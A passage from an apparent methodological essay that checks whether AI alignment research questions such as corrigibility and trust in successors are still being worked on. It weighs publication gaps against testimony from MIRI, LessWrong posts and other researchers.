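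Trust in successors would probably count as continuing, because the gap in posts is shorter than five years and *Understanding Trust* clearly qualifies. It would be undetermined under a four-year rule. There was activity in 2023, 2024 and 2025, but the 2024 posts are mainly requests for money and collaborators and may not qualify. Corrigibility counts as continuing under any reasonable reading of its papers.

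### Checking the verdicts against testimony

People who work on a question can say whether they have stopped, but they may speak only for themselves. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritise policy and public communication over research. Someone who treated MIRI as the whole field could have concluded that agent foundations ended that month. But Demski, who posted "Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding" in August 2024, had published *Understanding Trust* with two co-authors by March 2025, and Appel and Kosoy's paper even lists MIRI among its funders. The announcement indicated MIRI's priorities but was poor evidence that researchers had abandoned the questions.

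Other testimony points to continuing work. In the August 2025 essay on LessWrong, Alex Altair describes days spent reading mathematics and trying to prove theorems about agents, with no plans for experiments. A critic replied that a theory of agency ought to make testable claims about people and current AI systems. They disagree about whether the research is worthwhile, which suggests that people are still doing it. LessWrong also lists announcements of agent-foundations conferences at Carnegie Mellon University in 2025 and 2026.

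Testimony about neighbouring work needs more care. A post on the website of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, describes ARC's theoretical progress in 2025 as the fastest the writer had seen since 2022. ARC mainly studies how to explain and estimate what neural networks do, so the post shows that theoretical alignment research is active, but not that anyone at ARC is working on the four questions.

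Raemon (2025) recalls in *Why Corrigibility is Hard, and Important* that MIRI made a concerted attempt to solve corrigibility and brought in some very capable people. This helps explain why work might stop without an answer, which publication counts cannot show. Negative statements can also be mistaken for signs of abandonment. In 2024, Max Harms proposed making corrigibility an AI system's only goal, and in November 2025 posted "Serious Flaws in CAST" about that proposal. Eight months later, Harms announced a fund for corrigibility research.

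All of these sources have a stake in what they report. People who seek funding have a reason to describe their field as alive, and an organisation that has changed direction has a reason to describe the old one as hopeless. The researchers could write to people who used to publish on each question and ask when they last worked on it, why they stopped and who continued. They should collect these answers after the readers have reached their verdicts, so that they can check each against the other.

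The four questions are too well known to test the rules properly, because anyone designing the study would already know that all of them are still active. Smaller problems would be a better test. LessWrong's corrigibility page lists several, including "competence aversion", the problem of how to build an AI system that has no incentive to become good at some particular task, such as modelling human minds. Readers who do not know what became of these problems could apply the rules to them, and the people who proposed the problems could then say where the readers went wrong.
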